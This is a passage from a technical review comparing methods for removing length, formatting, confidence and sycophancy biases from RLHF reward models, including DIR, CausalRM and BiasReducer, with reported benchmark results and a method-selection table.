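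Correcting the score is often enough when a program can measure the feature, the preference is strong, and quality is roughly unrelated to the feature. For confidence, the program could count hedges or read the stated number. The correction also works for a closed model. When Huang and colleagues applied it to GPT-4's ratings of language models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 0.927 to 0.974. Calibrating 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor, so a developer can easily re-estimate the trend as a policy's answers change during training.

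### Retraining with a label for the feature

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, add a penalty to reward-model training. Their method, DIR, uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another and is zero only when the two are independent. DIR looks for a reward model that maximises

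$$I(\text{predicted choice};\ \text{prompt and answers}) - \lambda\, I(\text{predicted choice};\ b),$$

where $b$ is a label for the unwanted feature, such as which answer in the pair is longer. The usual Bradley–Terry loss stands in for the first term. For the second, a small neural network learns to predict $b$ from the difference between the two hidden states, and the reward model then learns to make that prediction harder. The penalty compares the log-probability that the network gives to the pair's real label with the average it gives to labels drawn from other pairs. If half the pairs have each label and the network gives the real one 90%, the penalty is $\ln 0.9 - \tfrac12(\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.1) \approx 1.10$. If it can do no better than 50%, the penalty is zero.

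DIR needs a label for every training pair. A program can label length by counting tokens, but for confidence someone has to judge which answer sounds more certain, or trust a language model to do it. Because the network is nonlinear, DIR can discourage patterns that a linear edit would miss. Like erasure, though, it removes some task signal when confidence and correctness are correlated, and $\lambda$ only controls how much.

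DIR reduced length bias modestly, with a correlation between score and length on RM-Bench of 0.468, compared with 0.533 for a standard reward model. The trained policies improved more clearly. A Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with DIR's scores averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks, compared with 63.9% for the best alternative Li and colleagues tested.

DIR worked best against a planted preference for formatting. A standard reward model trained on the contaminated data scored the bold version of an answer higher 89.0% of the time, and DIR reduced this to 51.2%, close to the ideal of 50%. Accuracy rose by 6.5 to 8.7 points in three of the four RewardBench categories and fell from 98.3% to 93.0% in the fourth.

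Li and colleagues also tried to remove two preferences at once, one for length and one for the planted phrase "Yes, you are right." They measured accuracy on pairs where the phrase appeared in the worse answer. In a dataset with 40% of pairs contaminated, accuracy was 82.6% for the standard model, 88.6% when DIR targeted only the phrase, and 84.4% when it targeted both. Adding the length penalty removed most of the gain against sycophancy, although with 80% contamination it lowered accuracy by only about a point.

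*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) instead separates the hidden causes of a text before training the reward model. The method assumes that some causes vary with the labelled feature and others are independent of it. A variational autoencoder learns the two groups separately. This network compresses a text into a short list of random variables and reconstructs the text from them. An extra penalty keeps the independent group statistically unrelated to the label, and the reward model trains on that group alone.

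Their first theorem gives conditions under which this separation is identifiable, meaning that the learned variables contain exactly the information in the independent causes, possibly in another form. The label must take at least two values, and changing it must change the probability of every event that depends on the unwanted causes. The guarantee applies to the ideal solution with unlimited data, so a trained network may not fully achieve this separation.

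This guarantee does not cover correctness if confident answers in the data are correct more often than hedged ones. Correctness is then not independent of confidence, so the method treats it as a cause to discard. A developer would first have to balance the data so that confident and hedged answers are correct equally often.

In the sycophancy experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right." was associated with correct answers in training, and Ng and colleagues weakened that link by varying amounts at test time. The lowest accuracy was 63% for their method, 47% for a standard reward model and 54% for the invariance method of Wang and colleagues. In a similar test with shoe reviews, where positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones size, the figures were 60%, 31% and 34%. All of these models were small and built on BERT, and 63% is weak when guessing gives about 50%.

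A second theorem removes the need for feature labels if several judges score the answers. Every judge's score must depend on all the legitimate causes, and no unwanted cause may influence all the judges' scores. The second condition would fail in the running case if every judge gave higher scores to confident wording. Ng and colleagues did not test this version.

### Retraining without a label

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* describes CausalRM, which needs only ordinary preference pairs. It compresses the hidden state into a causal part and a non-causal part, and the reward head can use only the causal part. A second head learns to predict the judge's choice from the non-causal part, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. This pushes everything useful for predicting choices into the causal part. A penalty discourages the causal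 part from keeping unnecessary information, and a reconstruction loss trains the two parts to jointly preserve the original hidden state.

CausalRM's accuracy on held-out preference pairs averaged 70.1% for maths and 72.3% for dialogue, compared with 67.9% and 70.6% for a standard reward model. Maths policies trained with CausalRM's scores answered 74.0% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.8% for policies trained with the standard model and 72.5% for those trained with the best alternative.

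In the test closest to removing an unwanted preference, the planted phrase "Sure, here is the response:" appeared in 80% of chosen training answers and 20% of rejected ones. At test time it appeared in 30% of both. Training on this data instead of clean data lowered accuracy on dialogue by 11.4 points for the standard reward model and 1.7 points for CausalRM.

This strong result is hard to explain from the training objective, which should have favoured keeping the phrase in the causal part because it helped to predict judges' choices. The penalty on information may have removed it, but confident wording could be harder to remove because it is spread through an answer and judges may actually prefer it. Calling such a preference unwanted requires outside evidence, which splitting the hidden state in two doesn't provide.

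### Editing compared with retraining

Liu and colleagues compared BiasReducer's edits to the reward head with two kinds of retraining. The stronger one was based on RRM, which builds extra preference pairs from the existing data and trains on both. The other fine-tuned each model on rewrites that changed one attribute at a time, to test whether such examples are more useful for training or for editing. The table gives the average accuracy gain across five reward models, in percentage points.

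| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Fine-tuning on rewrites | RRM-based training | BiasReducer, combined edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | +2.0 | +4.2 | +8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | +4.2 | +4.8 | +18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | +3.5 | +4.6 | +6.9 |

Editing had the highest average on every benchmark, but RRM-based training scored highest on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models. It reached 77.3% for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 75.6% for the combined edits, and 78.4% for GRM-8B, compared with 74.7%.

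This comparison comes from the paper that introduced BiasReducer, the editing method, and some of the experimental choices favoured editing. RRM was designed to train a reward model from a base language model, but here it was adapted to fine-tune finished reward models. BiasReducer also used the benchmark answers, without their preference labels, to choose its edits, while RRM-based training used only the original preference data. Editing had its largest lead on Arena-StyleConflict, which can reward overcorrection. On RM-Bench-Hard, editing led by 11 points on chat and 8 on code, but by about 2 on maths and safety.

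The results still give a developer good reason to try editing first. An edit changes one vector and is easy to undo. BiasReducer requires training an autoencoder and preparing rewrites, but the developer can reuse the edits on new datasets.

### Choosing edits without preference labels

For each new dataset, BiasReducer has to choose among corrections for seven attributes without knowing which answers people preferred. It calculates two numbers for each attribute:

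- how strongly the original scores vary with the attribute, measured by the absolute covariance between the score and the attribute's coordinate in the autoencoder;
- how much the attribute's edit would change the scores, on average and ignoring sign.

BiasReducer ranks the attributes by covariance and by score change, adds the two ranks, and starts with the attribute that has the lowest total. Suppose length ranks first for covariance and second for score change, for a total of 3, while confidence ranks third and first, for a total of 4. Length would then be corrected first.

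On JudgeBiasBench, the edits chosen this way included the most helpful one in 86% of cases, compared with 71% to 74% for either measure alone. With only 100 answer pairs, the selection matched the one from the full dataset in 89% of trials. A single edit chosen separately for each dataset gained 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points on the three benchmarks, while always using the edit that had done best on the original preference data gained 6.6, 10.1 and 1.0. However, Liu and colleagues chose separately for each of the seven bias categories in JudgeBiasBench, so they relied on the benchmark having already sorted the answers by type of bias, which a developer with one mixed dataset would not have.

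Both measures show how much influence an attribute has, but not whether that influence is unwanted. The developer should therefore check the proposed edits against answers of known quality before applying them.

### Matching the method to the situation

No fixed correction can produce the strict ordering of direct and hedged answers, because direct wording should raise the score of a correct answer and lower the score of an incorrect one. The developer instead needs training pairs in which the direct answer is preferred when both answers are correct and the hedged answer is preferred when both are incorrect. Leng and colleagues took this kind of approach when they fine-tuned a reward model to favour high confidence only on chosen answers, which reduced the trained policy's overconfidence.

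| Situation | Access | Labels | Number of features | Overlap with quality | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed reward model | Answers and scores | None, if a program can measure the feature | One or a few | Small | Local regression on the scores |
| One known feature and a linear reward head | Hidden states and reward head | Contrast pairs | One | Small | Nulling |
| Several known features that matter on different datasets | Hidden states and reward head | Preference pairs, text measurements and rewrites | Several | Small to moderate | BiasReducer |
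| Known feature that linear edits fail to remove | Full training | A feature label for every pair | One or two | Small | DIR |
| Unknown features | Full training | Preference pairs | Unknown | Unknown | CausalRM, with tests for suspected features |
| Feature that helps some answers and harms others | Full training | Correctness and feature labels | One | Large | Fine-tuning on pairs that show both cases |
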